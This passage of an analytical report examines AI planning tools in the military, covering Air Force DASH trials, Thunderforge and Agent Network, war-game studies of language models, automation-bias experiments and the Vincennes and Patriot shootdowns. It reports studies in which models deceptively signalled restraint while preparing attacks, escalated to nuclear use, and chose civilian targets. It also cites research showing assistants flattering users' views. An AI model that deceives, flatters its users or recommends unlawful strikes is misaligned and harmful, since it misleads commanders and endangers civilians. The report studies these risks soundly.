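After the strike, Palantir built new tools for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. An automatic comparison with Google Maps might well have flagged the school. In the invented example, a tool that caught half the bad records that reviewers missed would cut the expected errors from 12 to 6. But reviewers might then check less carefully. If the share they missed rose from 40 to 80 per cent, the expected errors would return to 12 (3,000 × 1% × 80% × 50%).

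## Courses of action written by language models

Language models can write a course of action, or candidate plan, in less than a minute. US forces have used the Maven Smart System mainly to find targets and match weapons to them, but since 2025 the Pentagon has also tested AI software that drafts plans. In one Air Force experiment, the best program produced usable plans about twice as often as people did. Officials' descriptions of these experiments seem to conflict. The results are also weaker evidence of how the software would perform in a wartime headquarters than the headline figures suggest.

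### From an order to a plan

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposed a design for software that would do most of a staff's planning. Park works for South Korea's defence ministry and Kim for its defence research agency.

Suppose a brigade uses such software to plan how to seize a bridge within 72 hours. A language model reads the division's plan and picks out the mission, the limits and the available forces. Other programs combine photographs, video and written reports into maps of the ground and the enemy. The software uses these maps to predict the enemy's most likely plans, then drafts courses of action for the brigade. It runs each draft through combat simulations suited to the size of the unit and selects the one most likely to succeed at the least risk.

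Park and colleagues want the software to follow doctrine, the armed forces' written guidance on how to fight. They would combine explicit rules with trained models so that officers can see the reasons for a plan. US Space Command tried a simpler method in November 2025. Its staff gathered doctrine and manuals for three AI tools to work from, then checked what the tools wrote (Oxford, 2026, *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*).

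Errors can enter at every step. The examples below are invented.

| Step | Possible error | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order | Misses that the division needs the bridge intact | An officer compares the task list with the order |
| Map the ground | Uses a map from before a flood | A drone photographs the river |
| Predict the enemy | Assumes the enemy reserve will come by road | The intelligence officer proposes other enemy plans |
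| Draft the plans | Gives one company two tasks at the same time | A scheduling program tests the timetable |
| Simulate the plans | Ignores the effect of surprise | Staff replay the plan with different assumptions |

Park and colleagues warn that a poor prediction of the enemy can ruin the plan. The simulation may not expose this mistake. If the software wrongly predicts that the enemy reserve will come by road, every draft will guard the road and the simulation will send the reserve down it, so all the drafts could pass.

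Choosing the best of many simulated plans also introduces error, because testing more plans gives the software more chances to find one that the simulation overrates. Suppose every plan would really take 20 hours, and the simulation's estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 2 hours. The fastest of three plans tested by a staff will appear to take about 18.3 hours on average, and the fastest of 100 tested by software about 15 hours. Running the winner through a different simulation would expose some of this false advantage.

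The simulation may also undervalue a plan that depends on surprise, one of the factors that Gallitelli considers hard to quantify. It could therefore rank a boat crossing below a road attack whose advantages are easier to measure.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Programmers from several companies and one Air Force team had about two weeks to build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The battle managers then tried the tools in a simulated war. The Air Force did not name the companies, and some of the tools may not have used language models.

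| Experiment | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Decision time fell to about a seventh | Machine errors "on par" with human errors |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | 10 plans in 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes for people | Accuracy "on par" with people, but some plans would not work |
| DASH 3 | Build courses of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% usable for the best tool, against 48% for people |

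In DASH 1, battle managers first worked without the new tools, then used them in similar scenarios. Henley (2025), an Air Force public affairs writer, reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the tools generated three times as many valid solutions as people had alone. Some of the gain in speed may have come from practice, because the battle managers always used the tools second.

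Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that not all of the AI plans in DASH 2 were viable. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he described the errors as subtle ones, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reported that the software was as accurate as people. This doesn't necessarily contradict Claude, because people also write plans that don't work.

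Even so, software that is only as accurate as people will produce far more bad plans than they do. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Henley mentions a case in which 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid. At that rate, 90 of the 300 would be bad. An officer who spent two minutes checking each option would need ten hours for one problem, so software would have to discard most of the options before anyone saw them.

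The plans in DASH 2 were also much narrower than a brigade's course of action, since the task was to choose the best weapon for each target. DASH 3, in September 2025, set harder problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, as saying his team saw no "hallucinations", the false statements that language models sometimes make up. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions". That describes how nearly finished those plans were, so it is compatible with the figure of 97 per cent, which is the share of one tool's plans that could work.

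Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The Air Force had deliberately given the human planners unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. They had about 20 pages to read beforehand and worked with unclassified approximations of their usual data. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

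The comparison also sets the best of several tools against people in general. If seven equally good tools each had an 85 per cent chance of producing a usable plan, and judges graded 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 93 per cent through luck alone. Such luck is unlikely to explain the gap between 97 and 48 per cent, but it is a reason to test the winner again on new problems.

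DASH 3 is therefore good evidence that software can beat people at unfamiliar planning problems once someone has prepared the data, but it does not show that software would beat an experienced staff on a familiar problem with incomplete reports. Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for producing an executable plan. If software did each step correctly 97 per cent of the time, and errors were independent and nobody caught them, only 67 per cent of plans would be free of errors (0.97¹³).

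In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for all three tasks in one experiment. Henley (2026) reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that, according to a captain, his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment a week earlier and could now finish five or six in that time. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data were still being analysed (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). A later experiment used a government-owned program to connect competing companies' tools, which should make it easier to replace a poor one. Henley does not report what share of the plans from that experiment were usable (*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*).

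### Thunderforge and Agent Network

Thunderforge is a Pentagon project to use AI agents in planning large campaigns. An agent is software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal, such as searching records, running a simulation and reporting the result. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, gave the main contract to Scale AI, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the US commands for the Pacific and Europe would get the software first.

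The Pacific command tested some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise that June. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which reproduces part of an IEEE Spectrum article, describes agents that criticise a war plan from the viewpoints of different military specialities and flag weaknesses planners may have missed. This is a promising use, because a staff can ignore a bad criticism without losing much. It could also help junior officers raise objections they would hesitate to make themselves.

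By January 2026 the more ambitious functions were still unfinished. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a Scale AI blog post, Tadross and Jonker (2026) wrote that agents "will be designed" to run thousands of simulations overnight.

In October a promotional campaign for Thunderforge claimed that planning teams had completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with results at least as good as control groups'. *Media Monitor* (2026), which advertises a Scale AI eBook, attributes the finding to independent testing by an unnamed "leading defense research organization". Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* appears on Defense One as sponsored content. The claim is plausible, since language models already help staffs read and extract information, but outsiders cannot assess it without knowing who took part, what they planned and who graded the results. The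 advertisements describe the software as deployed at both commands, but there is no public record of how often their staffs use it or whether a commander has adopted one of its plans.

The Pentagon launched a second project, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are contractors, and the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses are in military decision-making and "predictive targeting".

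The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the software doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Commanders therefore make the final choice, but the software influences it. If agents find 40 possible targets and display the five they rank highest, the commander may never consider the other 35. The department promised rigorous testing during development, but it has not published results or said which units use the network daily.

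An intelligence security official outside the project told Defense One that governing every agent in the department would be nearly impossible, because so many offices were building their own. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* also cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model must fail at tasks that need more computation than it can perform. This limit applies to a single answer of fixed length. Agents can take more steps or hand the calculation to another program, so Sikka's argument doesn't rule out reliable planning software. The official's concern is more practical, because an office can't correct an agent's errors if nobody tracks what the agent does.

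### Testing the models' judgement

A plan can satisfy every limit on fuel and time and still be illegal or reckless. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 for illegal and reckless choices in October 2025. The models played national leaders in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. On each turn they chose from a list of actions, and Drinkall recorded how often they attacked civilian objects and how many civilian casualties their choices implied.

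All three models sometimes chose civilian targets, which breaks the rule of distinction in the laws of war. Breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average casualty score rose 68 per cent, from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late turns. A planner that looks safe in a short test may therefore behave worse in a long crisis.

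Drinkall used publicly available models and did not claim to predict how versions adapted for the military would behave. The casualty scores came from values assigned to each action, not from a simulation of bombs hitting buildings. The comparison between models is more useful than the totals. It suggests that an office choosing a model for planning is also choosing how much legal risk to accept, even if it thinks it is buying ordinary software.

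Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, tested newer models in a simulated nuclear crisis in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met in six games, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 moves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action could differ, so a model could promise restraint while preparing an attack.

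At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and some of it resulted from accidents Payne had built into the simulation. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games with no fixed end but became far more aggressive as a deadline approached.

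Park and colleagues cite simulations of this kind as evidence that models can reason strategically. Payne's models predicted their opponents' behaviour and tried to deceive them, but skill at pursuing an aim is different from judging whether the aim is worth a nuclear war. The result also depends on the game, in which the models were instructed to act as leaders in a contest, with no indication that real people would die. The 329 moves came from only 21 games, so they are not independent tests.

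Human players can also be aggressive in war games, so a fair test must compare models with people. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a war game about a crisis between the United States and China, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play simulated versions of the same teams. They found that the people and models broadly agreed but differed significantly in particular actions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since all these studies, and those models could behave better or worse.

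Simulated play can reveal tendencies worth checking before a military buys a model, such as escalation under a deadline, but it cannot show what happens when a staff uses the model, because officers can reject its proposals. For example, if officers distrusted LLaMA 3.1 and rejected 90 per cent of its proposed civilian strikes, about 0.35 per simulation would get through (3.47 × 0.1). If they trusted Gemini 2.5 more and rejected only half of its proposals, 0.45 would get through (0.90 × 0.5). More strikes would then get through with Gemini 2.5, even though it proposed fewer. These rejection rates are invented, and measuring real ones would require officers to plan the same crisis with different models.

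### How a headquarters could misuse the drafts

Software that learns from doctrine may produce plans that an enemy can predict. The US Army publishes many of its manuals, so an opponent could give them to a similar model and ask how an American brigade would seize a bridge. If every brigade used the same model, plans across the whole army would share the same patterns. Human staffs copy doctrine too, and inexperienced planners often need it. Small Wars Journal reported that AI helped novices apply doctrine more deeply in a war game at the Army's staff college in November 2025. A commander could keep that benefit and also ask for one plan that departs from the manual, with an explanation of what the departure would gain.

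Language models may also rank plans according to what the user seems to prefer. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that five AI assistants tended to adjust their answers to match users' stated views, partly because people had rated agreeable answers highly in training. The commander's intent should influence a planning model's ranking. If the commander says that saving lives matters more than speed, a slower but safer boat crossing should move up the list, but it should not move up merely because the commander likes boats.

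A staff could test whether a language model is repeating the commander's preference by asking it to rank the same two plans twice, saying first that the commander favours the road attack and then that the commander favours the boats. If the ranking changes to match, the model is repeating the preference. Officers are also tempted to agree with their commander, but a commander who would suspect an ambitious major of flattery may assume that software has no reason to flatter.

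The speed of the software also gives headquarters a reason to cut staff. Small Wars Journal describes an experiment at the staff college in which 14 students analysed a mission by hand and two used AI agents. Finishing the same documents does not mean that two people can replace 14. The larger group can divide the checking between specialists, keep working when someone is ill and notice when a fuel estimate contradicts the medical plan.

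Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, make the best case for a smaller headquarters. It can move more easily and gives off fewer radio signals, so it is harder to find and bomb. They would cut the people who produce information and largely keep those who coordinate it and answer for it. They warn that a small staff may not cope if it loses its network or a section chief during a crisis. They want the Pentagon to test the idea in one headquarters first.

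This sequence is sensible, because a commander can remove a post in a day but may need years to train an experienced planner. The trial should include days when the network fails and the data contains planted errors. Otherwise it would show only how fast a small staff can write a plan, not whether the staff can still recognise a bad one. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon ran such a test before it cut Central Command's civilian-harm team.

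### The Chinese military's two kinds of distrust

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has a different reason to want automated planning. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and its own newspapers often publish doubts about whether its officers are ready for one. Dennis Blasko, a former US military attaché in Beijing, described these complaints in a 2019 War on the Rocks article. Planning software might help with all the weaknesses listed in one slogan, the "five incapables", which refers to officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected.

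Elsa Kania, an American researcher on the PLA, suggested in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that its leaders might turn to AI partly to make up for weaknesses in their personnel. That is plausible, but the PLA's slogans about those weaknesses are weak evidence for it, because military newspapers criticise officers to make them train harder. The US Army has also complained that its staffs lost much of their skill in detailed planning, and neither complaint shows that generals would rather trust a computer.

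Chinese researchers advertise the same gains in speed as American ones. In 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their system, built on the Chinese language model DeepSeek, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would have taken a conventional team 48 hours. As with DASH 2, it is hard to judge the system by its speed without knowing what share of its assessments were right.

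The Chinese Communist Party distrusts its officers' loyalty, and this discourages automated command. Political officers share authority with commanders in most units, and Party committees make important decisions collectively. A program that issued orders by itself would bypass these controls. In 2024 the South China Morning Post described a virtual commander that researchers at a PLA college in Shijiazhuang had built to act as a senior officer in large computer war games. They gave it full authority inside the simulation but kept it in the laboratory, in line with the rule that only the Party commands the armed forces.

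Party control is compatible with software that only gives advice, and may even encourage its use. A central headquarters could use such software to compare a distant commander's plan with its own and overrule the commander more quickly. This would ease worries about competence and loyalty but make local officers less willing to act when communications fail. Officers who expect punishment for bad news might send the software false reports, much as American units exaggerated their readiness in the 1970s.

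Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (CSET, 2024) reviewed dozens of journal articles by Chinese specialists and found worries about poor data, vulnerable networks and AI systems that officers could not trust or understand. The articles don't show whether PLA commanders have accepted these views. The PLA publishes too little about its exercises for outsiders to tell how often a commander follows a computer's plan, or what happens to one who refuses.

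## Experiments and incidents on officers' trust in computer advice

Officers' trust in computer advice affects how many of a program's errors and good recommendations influence what their unit does. Psychologists measure trust by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and recording when they follow it. In an experiment at West Point, where the US Army educates many of its future officers, cadets followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often as civilians did. But each cadet worked alone and faced almost no consequences for mistakes.

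Crews in combat have had less time and much more at stake than participants in experiments. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, misreported correct data from their computer and shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 American crews shot down two friendly aircraft with Patriot, an air-defence missile system whose software the Army had trained them to trust.

### The West Point experiment

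Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The civilians were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They first practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. In the ten test rounds they had only 7 or 10 seconds, and they could not see every feature clearly.

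After participants gave a first answer, a human analyst or an AI usually recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. They measured automation bias and algorithm aversion only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice.

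| Result | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Rejected right advice, as the researchers counted it | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted chance of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all trials. The 516 cadet trials include those in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. About half the advice was wrong, so the cadets made their 20 errors in roughly 258 trials, a rate of 7.8 per cent. The adjusted figures in the last row are based only on the trials with wrong advice, so they are about twice as high as the raw ones. They also allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and experience of and trust in AI.

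The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret because they seem to include every easier round with AI advice, even when that advice matched the cadet's first answer. Four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 such trials (236 × 5 × 4/9), which is close to the 516 counted. If so, a cadet who was right at first, received matching advice from the AI and kept the answer would count as having rejected right advice.

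The practice scores allow a rough estimate of how often people rejected a correction. Civilians were right 52 per cent of the time during practice and cadets 77 per cent. The estimate assumes that their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as their answers during practice, and that half the advice was right.

| Estimate | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with right advice | 796 | 258 |
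| First answer already right | 414 | 199 |
| First answer wrong, so the advice was a correction | 382 | 59 |
| Kept the wrong answer | 304 (80%) | 30 (51%) |

On these assumptions, the cadets were better than the civilians at both accepting corrections and resisting bad advice. The estimate could be far off, because people may have been less accurate under time pressure, but it casts doubt on the conclusion that cadets were just as averse to good advice as civilians. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

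### Did military training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in AI and high-stakes decisions probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. Their results give some reason to doubt it, because participants' background in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained after the researchers controlled for that background. Something else about the cadets, such as their motivation or nationality, may explain the gap. Most of the countries in the civilian survey were not the United States.

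The difference in skill also matters. With only two possible answers, a civilian who was right 52 per cent of the time did little better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from an AI that has supposedly passed extensive tests. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice aircraft give only a crude measure of skill.

The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT was released in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about new technology and that most people still know little about AI. Their reply is reasonable for the first answer, but people who have since noticed false information in a chatbot's answers might be less willing to change their own answer because of an AI's advice.

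Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, and the response was sensible given what the cadets had been told. But the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. An officer who relies on a supplier's claims about testing could likewise give extra weight to advice that is no more accurate.

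The experiment also did not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the computer gives no warning. Some Central Command staff reportedly made this kind of error before the Minab strike. The cadets also had no commander waiting for an answer and no career at risk. They received a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the points in their course for finishing the survey, however well they did.

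### What other experiments add

The 702 civilians came from a survey of 9,000 adults that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) analysed in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were more likely to rely on it too much, but this tendency levelled off among people with the strongest background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

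If the same thing happens as a person learns, a one-day course on AI could make some officers more likely to accept bad advice. The survey is weak evidence for that because it compared different people instead of following the same people through training. It also included few experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 respondents correctly answered both questions about how AI works.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an experiment with more senior officers. In October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems that would advise on strategy in a crisis, and varied the details of the systems. The officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reported that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming up with machines in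 a war against a near-equal enemy. These officers had the experience that the cadets lacked, but they only said how far they would trust a system. An officer who favours strict oversight might still approve a computer's recommendation at three in the morning because the commander wants an answer.

Real software would also be right much more often than the AI in the West Point experiment, which could make its errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer whose software has been right 200 times in a row has less reason to check the next answer than the cadets, who saw a lot of bad advice. The experiment may therefore underestimate how often officers would follow wrong advice at work.

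### The Vincennes and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship had Aegis, a system of radars, computers and displays for tracking aircraft and directing missiles. About seven minutes after takeoff, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

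Kahn and colleagues present the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the answer. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contradicts them. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in his endorsement of the findings that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to do that themselves. One operator decided that the airliner was an F-14 fighter after detecting a military identification signal, which may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

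Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but a sailor who passed on tracking data repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship. The officer advising the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on the display in front of him, but he relayed the report without doing so. He later said of the sailors, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain, Will Rogers, had a minute or less to decide whether to fire.

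The investigators thought that stress and expectation had probably distorted the sailor's reading. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, and people who expect an attack may misread evidence against one. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes another source of confusion. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about the old number, he got an accurate report of a descending aircraft, which was the American jet rather than the airliner. This could explain part of the mistake, though the sailor had also volunteered his false reports whenever the line was free.

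The chairman thought Rogers would probably have fired even without the altitude error, because the aircraft was approaching during a battle and had not answered warnings. But the head of Central Command thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal.

David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, made the opposite mistake during the same few minutes. He correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner, but he did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information from Aegis. His trust in the computer was reasonable, since its data was accurate, but he had no way of knowing that the Vincennes crew were misreporting it.

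### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

Patriot crews had the opposite problem in 2003, when their computer was wrong. Just before midnight GMT on 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

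A British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence summarised in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had followed the rules. The Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Had they waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The inquiry also found several other causes:

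- The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because its programmers had based it on weapons from around the world and not on those Iraq had.
- The Tornado's electronic identification system had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method.
- Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

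After this accident, commanders put their launchers on standby so that they could check a target again before firing. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) how the precaution failed about a week later. Radar interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screen. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

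The Army had good reason to use automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control each step. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged all nine missiles threatening the areas it defended, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. But the coalition also flew 41,000 sorties. If Patriot had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, a rate invented here for illustration, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. An operator who trusted every warning would then have been wrong about 31 per cent of the time, even though the system identified friendly aircraft correctly 99.99 per cent of the time.

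### Were the operators to blame?

The first explanations of both incidents focused on the crews. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported in 1988 that naval leaders had feared for the reputation of Aegis until leaks from the investigation blamed the sailors. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready, because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. But the defense secretary withdrew the only censure that Central Command had issued over the Vincennes, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew.

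Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) that the armed forces and their contractors made the important mistakes years before the incidents, when they designed the software. Two older theories focus on later stages. One holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another, and the other that experienced crews and a strong safety culture can prevent them. Ding thinks both overlook the "waterfall" method of buying software, in which officials settle the requirements first and users try the product only near the end, when correcting a bad design costs too much.

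His best evidence about the Vincennes is that its Aegis display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued for this feature in the 1970s, but his managers did not add it. Sailors in a battle therefore had to compare altitude readings taken at different times and work out the change themselves. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the written requirements with RCA in one meeting of a few hours. The chairman's verdict on the accident supports Jaffe. He said Aegis had performed as designed, but recommended examining a way to display "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large screens.

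Jaffe's account came after the accident, but auditors had already studied how Aegis was tested. GAO interviewed officials between September 1987 and March 1988 and found that crews in tests could often guess the direction, timing and type of the next threat. Such tests could not show how well people would read the displays when surprised. Ding also notes that the 153-page official report mentions Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

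The Patriot evidence is even stronger on one point, because testers had already found that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had fixed this or included it in operators' training. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports a July 2003 briefing in which the Army admitted that exercises had shown the system's identification of aircraft to be unreliable. Raytheon, which builds Patriot, told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board had confirmed that the system performed as designed, but this does not answer Ding's criticism of the design itself.

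As a contrast, Ding describes the August 2021 airlift from Kabul, when the Air Force scheduled flights with planning software from Kessel Run, its own software unit. The software had trouble loading as the number of flights grew, and programmers fixed it within 12 hours with help from its users. This is good evidence that close contact with users speeds up repairs, but weaker evidence about preventing shootdowns, because a scheduling program does not have to distinguish a friendly aircraft from a missile in one minute. Ding also cautions that the airlift was only one mission and that a mishap there would have had different consequences.

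His three main cases are all accidents, which makes it hard to tell how much the waterfall method increased the risk. Other ships used Aegis without shooting down an airliner, and Patriot stopped Iraq's missiles. To measure the effect, he would need accident rates for similar systems that the armed forces had bought in different ways.

Hawley also points to a cause that came after Patriot was designed, the Army's choice of automatic mode. The contractor had also built a mode that gave operators more control, and when Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. It reversed that policy after the 1991 Gulf War, when automatic mode seemed to have worked well against Iraqi missiles. Hawley says he warned system and training developers in 1992 that this was dangerous, and wrote a paper to make the case, but without success.

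This weakens the claim in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the conditions for meaningful human oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. The Army greatly reduced oversight of Patriot years after it entered service by changing its orders. It could also have increased oversight, for example by using automatic mode only during heavy missile attacks. The group's call for the government to assess designs before it signs a contract is better supported, since better training could not have added a climb indicator to the Vincennes's displays.

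### When an organisation orders its staff to trust

Laboratory researchers would have said that the crew that shot down the Tornado showed automation bias, since they acted on a false classification. But the crew had very little information with which to challenge it, and they had been trained to trust the system and fire early. Teaching them about psychological bias would have helped little unless the Army had also changed the rules, given them a better link to headquarters or corrected the software. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) also emphasise training, design and processes, and treat Patriot and Aegis as a case study in how organisational policies affect reliance on computers.

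Kahn and colleagues recognise this limit to the West Point results. They hold senior leaders responsible for errors caused by orders to trust a program too much, and suggest experiments with teams. An order can outweigh the difference they found between cadets and civilians. Suppose a program makes 100 wrong recommendations. At the adjusted rates, cadets would follow about 8 of them and civilians about 18. But if a commander orders both groups to approve every recommendation they can't disprove within 20 seconds, and each group can disprove only 10 in that time, both will approve 90.

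A team experiment could test such orders directly. One officer would read the screen, a second would relay the reading, and a third would decide, as on the Vincennes. The software would be wrong only once in 50 cases, so that participants would have time to become complacent. Researchers would tell some teams to trust the software and others to check a second source, and would penalise some teams for delay and others for mistakes. They would also record whether anyone who noticed an error spoke up, as Carlson could have done in 1988.
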